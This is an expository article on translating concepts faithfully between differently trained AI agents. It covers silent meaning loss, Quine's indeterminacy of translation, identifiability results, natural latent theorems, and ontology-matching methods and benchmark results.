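# Translating concepts faithfully between differently trained AI agents

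## What it means to translate a concept between two agents

AI agents that pass work to one another may use different concepts if they were trained or designed differently. A concept here is a distinction that an agent draws and uses, such as the one between a paid and an unpaid invoice. Translating a concept means finding something in the second agent that can stand in for the first agent's distinction. Database engineers met this problem when combining separately designed databases, and philosophers of language have long argued about it in human speech. Neural network researchers now study a version in which the concepts are patterns of numbers that nobody wrote down.

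In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical large urban power cut in which one agent manages the grid and another drafts public announcements. The grid agent stabilises a critical substation and reports that it is "stable". In power engineering, this means that the substation no longer threatens to set off a chain of failures, although it cannot yet carry a full load. The announcement agent learned the word from crisis-communication templates, where it means roughly "fixed", so it tells residents that power is back and they can use it normally. Thousands of appliances come on at once and overload the substation, causing a second blackout that is worse than the first.

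An error log would show nothing unusual here, because the whole message arrived and the receiver used every word of it and acted promptly. Silent loss is a change of meaning like this one that raises no error and passes whatever checks are in use. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) give a plainer example in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*: one agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases", meaning any case that raises a concern, and the other flags only the severe ones. A longer message would have prevented both failures, but only if one of the agents had had some reason to distrust the word. In *The Information Flow Approach to Ontology-Based Semantic Alignment*, Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer therefore presume that an expression from one agent differs in meaning from every expression of the other, even an identically spelled one, until evidence shows that the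 two match.

### Where an agent keeps its concepts

Concepts are easiest to inspect when they are in an explicit data model, such as a schema or an ontology. A schema consists of the tables, fields and constraints that organise a system's data. An ontology lists classes and relations, with logical axioms about them, such as that every invoice has exactly one payer. People also use "ontology" loosely for all the concepts with which an agent models the world. Different teams write schemas and ontologies for different purposes. Two insurers may each have a table called "claim", with a row for each accident in one and a row for each bill in the other. Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer say such differences arise because an ontology records an agreement among particular people about some part of the world, so even a very abstract one depends on its context.

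Many agents built on language models have no such list, so we can learn what "high-risk" means to one of them only from how it uses the word. Schoenegger and colleagues ask an agent whether the term applies to each event in a fixed set. They define the term's meaning for that agent as the way its answers divide the events into those where it says yes, those where it says no, and those where it stays neutral. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), different standing instructions and separate updates can change this division, so even copies of one model can differ.

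In one experiment, two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, were each fine-tuned on 150 content-moderation examples, with the two sets deliberately labelled differently. Of six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed the test for shared meaning. The test also rejects terms with too few comparable verdicts, so the other four may not all have diverged. Across all six terms, the copies contradicted each other in only 5.3% of comparisons on fresh cases, which a casual check could easily miss.

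A neural network represents a concept as activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers compute at each position in the input. These numbers depend on more than the task. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the reverse order, and both then went through the same final training on all ten. In 16 of the pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their internal representations still differed, averaging 0.139 on a score where zero means full agreement. In a longer run with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 shared training steps.

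Both networks still contained the information. When Mutlu trained a new, simple classifier on each network's activations, with 500 examples per digit, the two classifiers did about equally well. The networks were tiny, though, and the matched pairs behaved similarly but not identically, disagreeing on about 3% of individual images.

### Quine's problem: alike in behaviour, different inside

W. V. O. Quine described the general difficulty for human speakers in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagines a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, with no interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that it means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and recording assent and dissent. But "undetached rabbit part" would pass the same tests, because a part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could try to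 separate the two meanings by pointing to the ear and then the foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine answered that the phrase the linguist translates as "is the same as" could equally mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and the speaker would say yes on either reading. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible, which he called the indeterminacy of translation.

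Philosophers dispute how much this proves. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in any science, and that nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation would remain undetermined even after we had settled on a complete theory of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* separates two claims in his position. The first, that reference is indeterminate, is easy to prove, because if we replace every object with a stand-in and adjust every predicate to fit, each sentence keeps its overall import. The second, that whole sentences could have rival translations with different import, has no such proof, and Quine later called it a conjecture. A good translation manual must presumably preserve how sentences relate to each other and to observation, and it is unclear whether two manuals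 could do both and still differ in this way.

Two neural networks can give the same answers while representing their inputs differently. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies a two-layer linear network, which turns an input x into the output W₂W₁x and has hidden activations h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product of the two unchanged. The network then gives the same answer to every input, but its hidden activations change from h to Qh. Braun and colleagues could even arrange the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without spoiling the network's answers. The same hidden activations can also serve different functions. They found that the choice of representations narrows when a network has to stay accurate while noise disturbs its weights, because it must then use representations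 that reflect its task.

Exactly equal behaviour constrains the internal representations of some models. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study a family that includes many language models. Such a model computes a vector f(x) for the input x, holds a vector g(y) for each possible output y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Suppose two models give identical probabilities for every input and output, and their vectors span the whole space (the "diversity condition"). Then their input vectors satisfy f(x) = A f′(x) for a single invertible matrix A, so the representations differ by a linear change of coordinates that a translator could in principle recover.

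Nielsen and colleagues then prove that the guarantee fails when the models' predictions match only approximately. For any positive tolerance, there are two models whose predictions differ by less than that tolerance but whose internal vectors are not related by any linear map. The difference is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ. To construct such a pair, they shuffle which region of the space belongs to which answer, then lengthen the output vectors until both models put nearly all their probability on the same top answer. This shrinks the remaining difference between the predictions towards zero. They also found marked internal differences between image classifiers of similar accuracy trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Separately trained models usually agree only approximately, so this negative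 result is the relevant one for most practical purposes.

None of this shows that translation usually fails. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) restates Quine's problem for two agents that make the same predictions using different latent variables, the unobserved quantities a model uses to explain its observations. Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn words from a handful of examples and that separately trained networks often converge on similar representations. They look for conditions that would guarantee a translation, which they call the natural latent conditions.

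### Four standards of faithfulness

Quine judged communication by its results: it succeeds if the conversation runs smoothly and each side can predict the other's reactions. Engineers have used other criteria. Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer, in *Formal Support for Representing and Automating Semantic Interoperability*, found some researchers who counted two concepts as equivalent if they covered the same instances, and others who required the same logical models or the same consequences. They concluded that the right choice depends on what the systems are for. A faithful translation is accordingly one that preserves a stated property, and four such properties cover most of what people want from it:

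- Same reference: the term and its translation apply to exactly the same cases.
- Same inferences: whatever follows from a statement in the sender's system also follows from its translation in the receiver's.
- Same effect on the receiver: the receiver does with the translated message what the sender's concept called for.
- Recovery after a round trip: translating from A to B and back to A returns the original.

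Of these, reference can be tested most directly, provided both agents can look at the same cases. Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer describe FCA-Merge, a method for merging ontologies that treats two concepts as equivalent if and only if they classify the same set of documents.

A translation i preserves inferences if, whenever a conclusion Δ follows from premises Γ in the sender's theory, i(Δ) follows from i(Γ) in the receiver's. The converse need not hold, so the receiver may still draw conclusions that the sender would not. A shared vocabulary does not guarantee that inferences are preserved, because two systems can share an ontology but reason by different logics. For example, if one logic lets a proof use the same premise twice and the other forbids it, the stricter system should reject some of the answers it gets back.

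A round trip requires only the two translators and a comparison of the result with the original. Because it uses no shared cases and no access to the receiver's workings, this check is attractive but weak.

Suppose two insurers' agents, A and B, both use "approve" and "reject" in the ordinary way, but a translator between them swaps the two words in both directions. If f translates from A to B and g from B to A, then f(approve) = reject and g(reject) = approve, and likewise for the other word. The round trip is perfect, since g(f(x)) = x for both words, but B refuses payment on every claim that A approves. The translation preserves neither reference nor the effect on the receiver for any claim.

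The inference standard is less decisive, because the result depends on which rules the agents have and what else the translator swaps. If the only axiom is that every claim is either approved or rejected and never both, the swap preserves it. If there is also a rule that approved claims lead to payment, the translation produces "rejected claims lead to payment", which B's rules do not support, so a logical check catches the error. But if the translator also swaps "pay" and "withhold", the check passes again. Quine argued that departures from the right translation can offset one another in this way, preserving every connection among the sentences. He added that the more firmly a sentence is connected to something observable, the less its translation can diverge. In this example, a claim file that both agents can read or a bank transfer would expose the swap.

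Quine's linguist has nearly the same problem. He has worked out that "Evet" and "Yok" are the words for yes and no, but not which is which. He repeats the speakers' own statements back to them and notes which word they answer with. He also tries each word as a reply to their remarks and takes the one they receive more calmly to mean "yes". Quine admits that these methods are inconclusive, but they do test the words against the speakers' behavior and not just against each other.

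The swap also does harm when both a question and its answer are translated. Ontology Matching's *Terminology*, the glossary of Euzenat and Shvaiko's textbook on the subject, describes a form of mediation in which one translation converts the query and another converts the answer. Suppose A asks which claims B has approved. The swap turns this into a request for the rejected ones, so B returns claim 17, marked "reject". The swap then turns "reject" into "approve", and A reads that claim 17 is approved, which fits the question but is false.

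A failed round trip, however, need not mean a bad translation. If A distinguishes "approved in full" from "approved with conditions" and B has only "approved", translating back to A cannot restore the difference, though B may still pay exactly the claims it should. A translation can also meet one of the other standards and fail another. Two agents may agree on which claims are urgent, while one answers them within the hour and the other within the week. Or a translator may render "suspected fraud" as "incomplete". The receiver would withhold payment under either label, so the mistake stays hidden until someone writes to the customer to explain the delay.

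### Correspondence, alignment and mapping

A translator starts with a correspondence, which is a claim that a concept of one agent is equal to, narrower than or broader than a concept of the other. *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (2026) gives the usual notation, which records the two entities, the relation between them and a confidence value, usually between 0 and 1. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) points out that the confidence value does not measure the risk of acting on the claim. Logical tests for coherence and conservativity are designed to detect some of the damage that a wrong correspondence can do. A set of correspondences between two ontologies or schemas is an alignment. A mapping is an executable rule that converts one agent's data or internal states into the other's. Some authors call a single correspondence a mapping,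 while Euzenat and Shvaiko reserve the word for an alignment that runs in one direction and gives each source entity at most one target.

*Semantic Integration through Invariants* (Gruninger and Kopena, 2005) divides integration into generating mappings, determining that they are correct, and executing them. For a full translation, the translator first has to determine which standard of faithfulness the task requires and whether the receiver can express the concept at all. It then proposes correspondences, tests them, builds a mapping from those that pass, and runs it. Afterward, it has to check what the receiver does with the result and repeat the tests whenever either agent changes.

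## Deciding whether a concept can be translated at all

A search for a translation may fail because it wasn't thorough enough or because no translation exists. The natural latent conditions of Wentworth and Lorell guarantee that a translation exists between two idealised agents, Alice and Bob. Both are Bayesian, meaning that each has a probability model of the world and updates it on evidence by the rules of probability. Alice wants a guarantee that, whichever latent variable (or latent) Bob uses, hers is a function of it, so that the value of his determines the value of hers.

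### The natural latent theorem

Alice and Bob both model two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a gas or two batches of coin flips. Write Λᴬ for Alice's latent and Λᴮ for Bob's. The setup makes two assumptions:

- Agreement on observables: both models give the same probability P(X₁, X₂) to every combination of values.
- Mediation: each agent's latent Λ explains all the dependence between the observables, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, learning X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂.

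The agents may disagree about everything else. The guarantee also requires Alice's latent to satisfy redundancy, which means that either observable alone determines its value, so Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring any reasonably large region gives the temperature of the whole gas, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region gives no further information about the state of a distant one.

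Their main result, "mediator determines redund", is that if Λᴮ is a mediator and Λᴬ is a redund (any variable that satisfies redundancy), then Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ. Intuitively, everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Λᴮ. The value of Λᴬ is fully present in both observables, so it must also be present in Λᴮ.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves this from the standard rules for entropy, and such a proof takes only two lines. H(Y | Z) is the average number of bits someone who knows Z still lacks about Y, and I(Y; Z) is the number of bits Y and Z share.

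H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) = H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ, X₁) + I(Λᴬ; X₁ | Λᴮ)

≤ H(Λᴬ | X₁) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λᴮ) + H(Λᴬ | X₂)

Dropping the assumption that Λᴮ is useless cannot increase the first term, because extra knowledge never adds uncertainty on average. For the second term, the information Λᴬ shares with X₁ is at most the information X₂ shares with X₁ plus the part of Λᴬ missing from X₂. If the conditions hold exactly, all three terms on the last line are zero, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

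This algebra assumes a single probability distribution over both agents' latents, which is open to question because each latent exists only inside its own agent's model. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* addresses this objection by replacing the random variables with particular values and measuring information by the length of the shortest program that produces them. The proof then works almost unchanged.

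The guarantee holds in only one direction. Suppose Alice's latent is the temperature of the gas and Bob's is the position and speed of every molecule in the first region. Bob can compute the temperature from his latent, but Alice cannot recover the molecules' positions and speeds from hers. So Bob can represent Alice's concept, but he may draw many distinctions that she cannot express. Each latent determines the other only if both are natural.

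Redundancy is also necessary. Bob may use any latent that explains the dependence between X₁ and X₂. X₁ itself qualifies, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing about X₂ from seeing X₁ again, and X₂ qualifies for the same reason. A guarantee for every latent Bob could choose must cover both, so Λᴬ has to be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is what redundancy requires. Mediation on Alice's side, the requirement that Λᴬ explain the dependence, excludes concepts with only one possible value. Such a concept would be a function of anything Bob might use, but it would be worthless.

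### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real latents rarely meet these conditions exactly. Let ε_med be the dependence that Bob's latent doesn't explain, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain when only one observable is known. The inequality above then gives H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med = 0. The medians nearly always match, and someone who knows the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The bound is therefore about 0.12 bits. It can be halved because the first batch determines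 its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero.

Alice's concept might be "this coin favours heads" and Bob's the coin's exact bias. Bob can nearly always tell whether Alice's concept applies. Hers is not a natural latent, because two batches of flips from a coin that favours heads still resemble each other in ways that "favours heads" does not explain. But the proof does not require hers to be one. Any concept that both observables reveal can be translated, even if it explains little of their resemblance.

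*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low conditional entropy, which is an average, implies that some function of Bob's latent gives the right answer with high probability. It does for a concept with finitely many values. By a standard inequality, always guessing the most likely value gives an error probability of at most half the conditional entropy in bits, so 0.12 bits allows errors in at most 6% of cases. Those errors can still fall in the cases that matter most. In Carol's case, nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half, so the translation would be almost useless to an agent whose work was sorting out nearly fair coins.

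### A concept that does not carry over

Suppose an insurer runs two fraud checks on every claim. Each flags half the claims, and they agree on 90% of them. Alice takes the first check's verdict, X₁, as her concept of fraud and treats the second check as a copy with a 10% error rate. Bob does the reverse, taking the second check's verdict, X₂, as his concept and treating the first check as the faulty copy. Both models predict that the checks will both flag 45% of claims, both clear 45%, and disagree on the other 10%, with each check alone flagging 5%. Each concept, used as a latent variable, fully explains the dependence between the two checks.

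Even so, Bob's concept leaves this much of Alice's undetermined:

H(X₁ | X₂) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

That is nearly half the information in a yes-or-no distinction. If Bob assumes Alice's "fraud" means the same as his, he will be wrong about one claim in ten, and the agents won't discover the error no matter how many of their predictions about the two checks they compare.

Choosing a better concept would only partly help Alice. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* describes the simplest latent that fully explains a dependence like this one. It is a hidden fair bit, which we could call the true verdict, and each check independently misreports it about 5.3% of the time. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen point out that a copy of one observable and a constant are available as concepts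 for any pair of observables. In the fraud example, the three concepts compare as follows.

| Alice's concept | Dependence it fails to explain (bits) | Undetermined if Bob uses X₂ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict of the first check | 0 | 0.469 |
| Hidden true verdict | 0 | 0.298 |
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 |

### How often natural latents exist

No exact natural latent exists for the two fraud checks. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the observables are independent once we know that common value. *Two classical answers* connects this condition to two older measures. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much two people could agree on with certainty if each saw only one of the variables. In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked how much information it takes to explain all the dependence between the variables. Their mutual information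 lies between these two quantities, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. For the fraud checks, the Gács-Körner quantity is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's quantity is 0.873 bits.

If X₂ is an exact copy of a fair bit X₁, the two observers can agree on one full bit. Even a little noise reduces the amount they can agree on with certainty to zero. If an unrelated coin flip replaces X₂ 1% of the time, the variables still share 0.955 bits, but every combination of values is possible, so no informative function of X₁ is certain to match a function of X₂.

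Most natural latents in practice are therefore approximate, and *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates how good the approximation can be. Its example is Alice and Bob watching a room through different cameras. For any concept, it measures the information that one feed lacks and the other would supply. If the feeds are normally distributed with correlation ρ, at least one feed lacks at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits of any concept that explains all their agreement, or 0.463 bits when ρ is 0.9. This minimum rises towards half a bit as the feeds become more alike, but is zero when they are identical.

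A biased coin shows where the half bit comes from. Alice and Bob each see a long run of flips, and the shared concept is the coin's exact bias. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit more information about the bias, however much data she already had. For normally distributed feeds, a concept that leaves some of the agreement between them unexplained can do better than half a bit, but the larger of its two errors still approaches about a fifth of a bit as the correlation nears 1. Coarser concepts, like "favours heads", avoid most of this loss because they ignore the decimal places where the two runs' estimates differ.

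The calculations for cameras and dice allow stochastic latents, which may contain randomness that the observables don't determine. The translation guarantee needs deterministic latents, whose value can be (nearly) determined from any one observable. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that the existence of the first kind implies the existence of the second, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof and found a fatal flaw in one step. A year later, Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, published a new proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with a total error at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's.

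One reader objected that an AI-written proof might establish something other than the intended theorem. Another reader had already formalised the conjecture independently, without AI, and confirmed that the proof also covered that version. The proven multiple is still too large, though later work reduced it from 1,771 to 96. At 96, a total stochastic error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic latent with a total error below 0.96 bits, which is no use for a yes-or-no concept. The true multiple is probably much smaller. Harwood and Gillen's numerical searches on small cases found nothing above about 1.82, and the best proven lower limit is now about 1.948.

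### When the agents' predictions or observables differ

The approximate theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. A 2024 post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, gives an example in which their predictions differ. Alice and Bob consider a channel with a million-bit input and a million-bit output. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits, which is small compared with a million. Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty because he expects the input and output to share almost no information. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but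 they differ by a million bits.

This rules out any general bound on the difference between natural latents that depends only on the divergence between predictions. Whether ordinary agents face this problem is less clear. In the discussion below the post, one commenter argued that such agents really do live in different worlds, and that two models trained on slightly different data are unlikely to differ in this way. A single use of the channel would make Alice and Bob agree, because a million matching bits would outweigh Bob's doubts. But his concepts would change completely, an extreme case of what Peter de Blanc called an ontological crisis. Two agents that agree on everyday cases could still disagree in this way about an event that neither has seen.

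*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also offers a partial fix. Each agent builds its latent by resampling, drawing a new value for each observable from its probabilities given the other observables. The agents still disagree about which values their latents are likely to take, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observables. The general version of this bound gets worse as the number of observables increases.

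The agents must also divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Suppose two insurance offices each file one report in January and one in July. Each report shows how stormy the month was, which is the same for both offices, and how strict the office is, which stays the same all year. All these quantities are independent. If Alice divides the reports by office, her natural latent is the weather in the two months. If Bob divides them by month, his is the strictness of the two offices. The agents make identical predictions about all four reports and both latents are exactly natural, yet neither latent contains any information about the other.

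Even when agents agree on a subject, the way they divide it into observables affects how useful Wentworth and Lorell's error bound is. The bound grows with the number of observables, so it is poor when each of 1,000 die rolls is a separate observable. Treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other is likely to give a much better bound.

### Identifiability: when equal predictions fix the representation

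Identifiability theorems concern how far a model's behaviour determines its internal variables. The theorem for language models described earlier, in which identical output probabilities imply f(x) = A f′(x), also provides the matrix A. If one output serves as a reference, the log of the ratio of output y's probability to the reference's is f(x)·(g(y) − g(reference)), because the normalising constant cancels. Two models with the same probabilities have the same log ratios. Suppose the vectors have m components. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the difference vectors g(y) − g(reference) for m outputs, chosen so that these vectors are linearly independent in the first model, and let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the same outputs in the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

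So a translator can compute A from the output vectors alone, without running either model. If it can read something from one model with a weighted sum w·f(x), it can read the same thing from the other with the weights Aᵀw. The theorem requires more outputs than dimensions, a condition language models easily meet. Nielsen and colleagues note that GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens and vectors whose dimensions number in the thousands.

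The theorem covers only the last layer of models with the same outputs and the same vector length. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports an extension to models with different vector lengths, whose representations match on a linear subspace. Its own main theorem shows that, under its conditions, the representations in earlier layers are nearly fixed up to a rigid transformation, such as a rotation.

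When two models' outputs agree only approximately, a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between them does not guarantee a linear map between the models' representations. Changing the probabilities of outputs that both models rate very unlikely barely affects the divergence, but it can require large changes to the representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, instead compare the models' logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) that a model converts into probabilities. They prove that if the logits are close on average, the representations must be close to linearly related. The guarantee weakens if the logits hardly vary in some direction.

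If every output has probability at least τ, a small divergence implies close logits, but the bound is too loose to be useful. The squared logit distance can be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the practical effect by training student networks to imitate a teacher. On SUB, a set of images with labelled attributes, simple linear classifiers could recover the attributes from a student trained to match the teacher's logits, but did extremely badly with a student trained the usual way, by minimising divergence from the teacher. Both students could have passed a test that checked only their answers.

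An invertible linear map between two representations also does not identify individual concepts. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that a supervised classifier with enough capacity recovers the variables behind its data only up to linear mixing, and only the part of them that matters for the classification. "Urgent" and "expensive" might each be spread over many coordinates, and a distinction the training task never needed might be absent. Recovering each variable separately requires further conditions on the data and the network.

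### From existence to a usable translation

Wentworth and Lorell treat everything an agent uses to explain X₁ and X₂ as one variable, but a real agent has many concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers this more general case. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of his result. In condensation, each group of observables can have its own latent for what its members share. In the summary's main example, 36 points fall into four clusters, which form two larger groups. Each cluster has a latent for its centre, and each larger group has a higher-level latent for its own centre.

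Two agents with perfect condensations need not agree latent by latent. Alice's latent for a cluster is a function of Bob's latent for the same cluster together with all of his latents above it. This is because Alice may record a fact under the cluster that Bob records under the broader group containing it. With imperfect condensations, a translator may also have to draw on a few neighbouring concepts. A term with no single counterpart in the other agent's vocabulary may therefore still be translatable with the help of broader terms.

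A function from Bob's latent to Alice's can also exist but be impractical to compute. For example, Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of X₁. Encryption with a fixed key is one-to-one, so this latent explains the dependence as well as X₁ does and determines every natural latent Alice could have. But computing hers from it would require breaking the cipher or obtaining the key. A bound on conditional entropy doesn't limit how much computation this takes.

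Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those latents. They add that the agents must still work out which word refers to which latent. If a concept has two equally common values, Alice and Bob cannot use frequencies to detect a swap like the one between "approve" and "reject", so they have to compare what each value implies about X₁.

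## Finding candidate correspondences between explicit vocabularies

When both agents keep their concepts in schemas or ontologies, a program called a matcher can compare them and propose correspondences, such as ⟨A: motor claim, B: vehicle claim, equal, 0.9⟩, where 0.9 is the confidence value. Most matchers gather evidence that two entities mean the same thing, combine it into a score, and choose a set of pairs. These pairs are candidates that still need testing.

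### Evidence and scores

Names are the easiest evidence to use. A matcher counts the words or letters that two labels share, so it can pair "claim_date" with "date of claim". Structure helps too, because two classes are more likely to match if they have similar parents, properties and neighbours. If both systems hold records of the same things, the matcher can check whether two classes cover the same records. Background knowledge helps when the names have nothing in common, as when a medical thesaurus lists "heart attack" as a synonym for "myocardial infarction".

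Matchers find more correspondences when they use background knowledge, but they take longer. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, by Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, reports on OAEI, an annual comparison of matchers. LogMap, a long-established matcher, found 84.8% of the known correspondences between an ontology of mouse anatomy and one of human anatomy. LogMap-Bio, which also uses other biomedical ontologies, found 91.1%, but it took 29 minutes instead of 8 seconds, and more of its matches were false.

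*Open Ontologies* (Rovai, 2026) combines the evidence by adding up six signals, each between 0 and 1, with fixed weights. The table applies those weights to invented signal values for two pairs of classes from two insurers.

| Signal | Weight | "Motor claim" and "vehicle claim" | "Claim" (an accident) and "claim" (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar labels | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Shared properties | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0 |
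| Shared parents | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared instances | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Similar restrictions | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Similar neighbours | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.605 | 0.85 |

The second pair scores 0.85 instead of 0.25 because the score is the label similarity times 0.85 when every other signal is zero. Many ontologies record little besides names, and without this rule hardly any of their classes would match. But with a threshold of 0.80, which gave Rovai's best results, the matcher accepts the false friend (same name, different meaning) and rejects the real match. If the two "claim" classes shared one property out of ten, their score would drop to 0.27 and the matcher would reject them, even though the shared property is evidence for a match.

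LogMap also depends heavily on names. One OAEI test uses facts that link drugs, genetic factors and symptoms but have no labels of their own, and LogMap matched none of them. It found matches after Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues added labels, but changing what the labelled facts were linked to did not change its answers.

### Choosing the pairs

A threshold removes low-scoring pairs but may leave several candidates for one concept. Many matchers therefore add one-to-one selection, which keeps a pair only if each concept is the other's best match.

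We can measure the effect of these choices if experts have already listed the correct pairs. Precision is the share of returned pairs that are on the experts' reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the matcher returned. Suppose the list has 100 pairs and a matcher returns 90, of which 72 are on the list:

- Precision = 72/90 = 0.80
- Recall = 72/100 = 0.72
- F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / (0.80 + 0.72) = 0.76

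F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a matcher must do well on both to get a high F1.

On the anatomy test, Rovai got an F1 of 0.728 without one-to-one selection and about 0.83 with it. Five very different sets of weights gave almost the same result, because most of the anatomy classes have no structural data and their scores depend on the label rule. The threshold mattered more than the weights. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.85 increased precision from 0.643 to 0.977 but reduced recall from 0.811 to 0.689.

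One-to-one selection fails when a concept corresponds to a combination of others. One conference ontology might have a class "accepted paper", while another has only "paper" and a property for the decision. "Accepted paper" then corresponds to "paper whose decision is acceptance". Only one system, Matcha, tried the OAEI's 2025 test of such correspondences between conference ontologies, and it got none of them right.

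### What a good score hides

Some of the pairs counted as correct in an F1 of 0.76 may have the wrong relation. One setting in the OAEI's drug test deliberately accepts any relation between two items that should be linked. Suppose that for 12 of the 72 correct pairs in the example, the matcher returned "equal" when A's concept is narrower than B's. If we count those as errors, only 60 pairs are correct and F1 falls to 0.63. Such errors can mislead the agents. If the alignment equates A's "windscreen claim" with B's "motor claim", then whenever B reports a motor claim, A will take it to be about a broken windscreen.

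F1 also gives every missed pair the same weight. The 28 missing pairs could all be obscure, or one of them could be "suspected fraud". They are likely to be difficult pairs, since those with identical names are easy to find. On the anatomy test, a baseline that accepts only identical names has an F1 of 0.766. The organisers therefore also report recall on the pairs whose names differ. The baseline scores zero, LogMap 0.602 and Matcha, the overall winner, 0.82.

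The reference list can be wrong too. If 10 of the 18 pairs marked as false in the example were correct pairs that the experts had overlooked, the matcher would have found 82 of 110 correct pairs, for an F1 of 0.82, with the same output. In the OAEI's conference test, the matcher LSMatch scored 0.57 against the experts' original list. It scored 0.66 against a list of only those pairs that at least half of a group of people accepted.

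### Matching without a reference list

Most pairs of vocabularies have no reference list. *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* describes a survey in which LogMap compared 1,653 pairs of public ontologies. It found no correspondences for 1,006 of the pairs, exactly one for 213, and ten or more for only 95. LogMap may have missed some correspondences, so a zero does not show that two ontologies have no concepts in common.

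The researchers then ran other matchers on eight of the pairs with more overlap, and their results differed widely. One task was to match a NATO data model for exchanging command information with an ontology for mobile apps that adapt to their surroundings. LogMap proposed 234 correspondences, while AgreementMakerLight, another established matcher, proposed 34. All eight families of matchers agreed on only 11.

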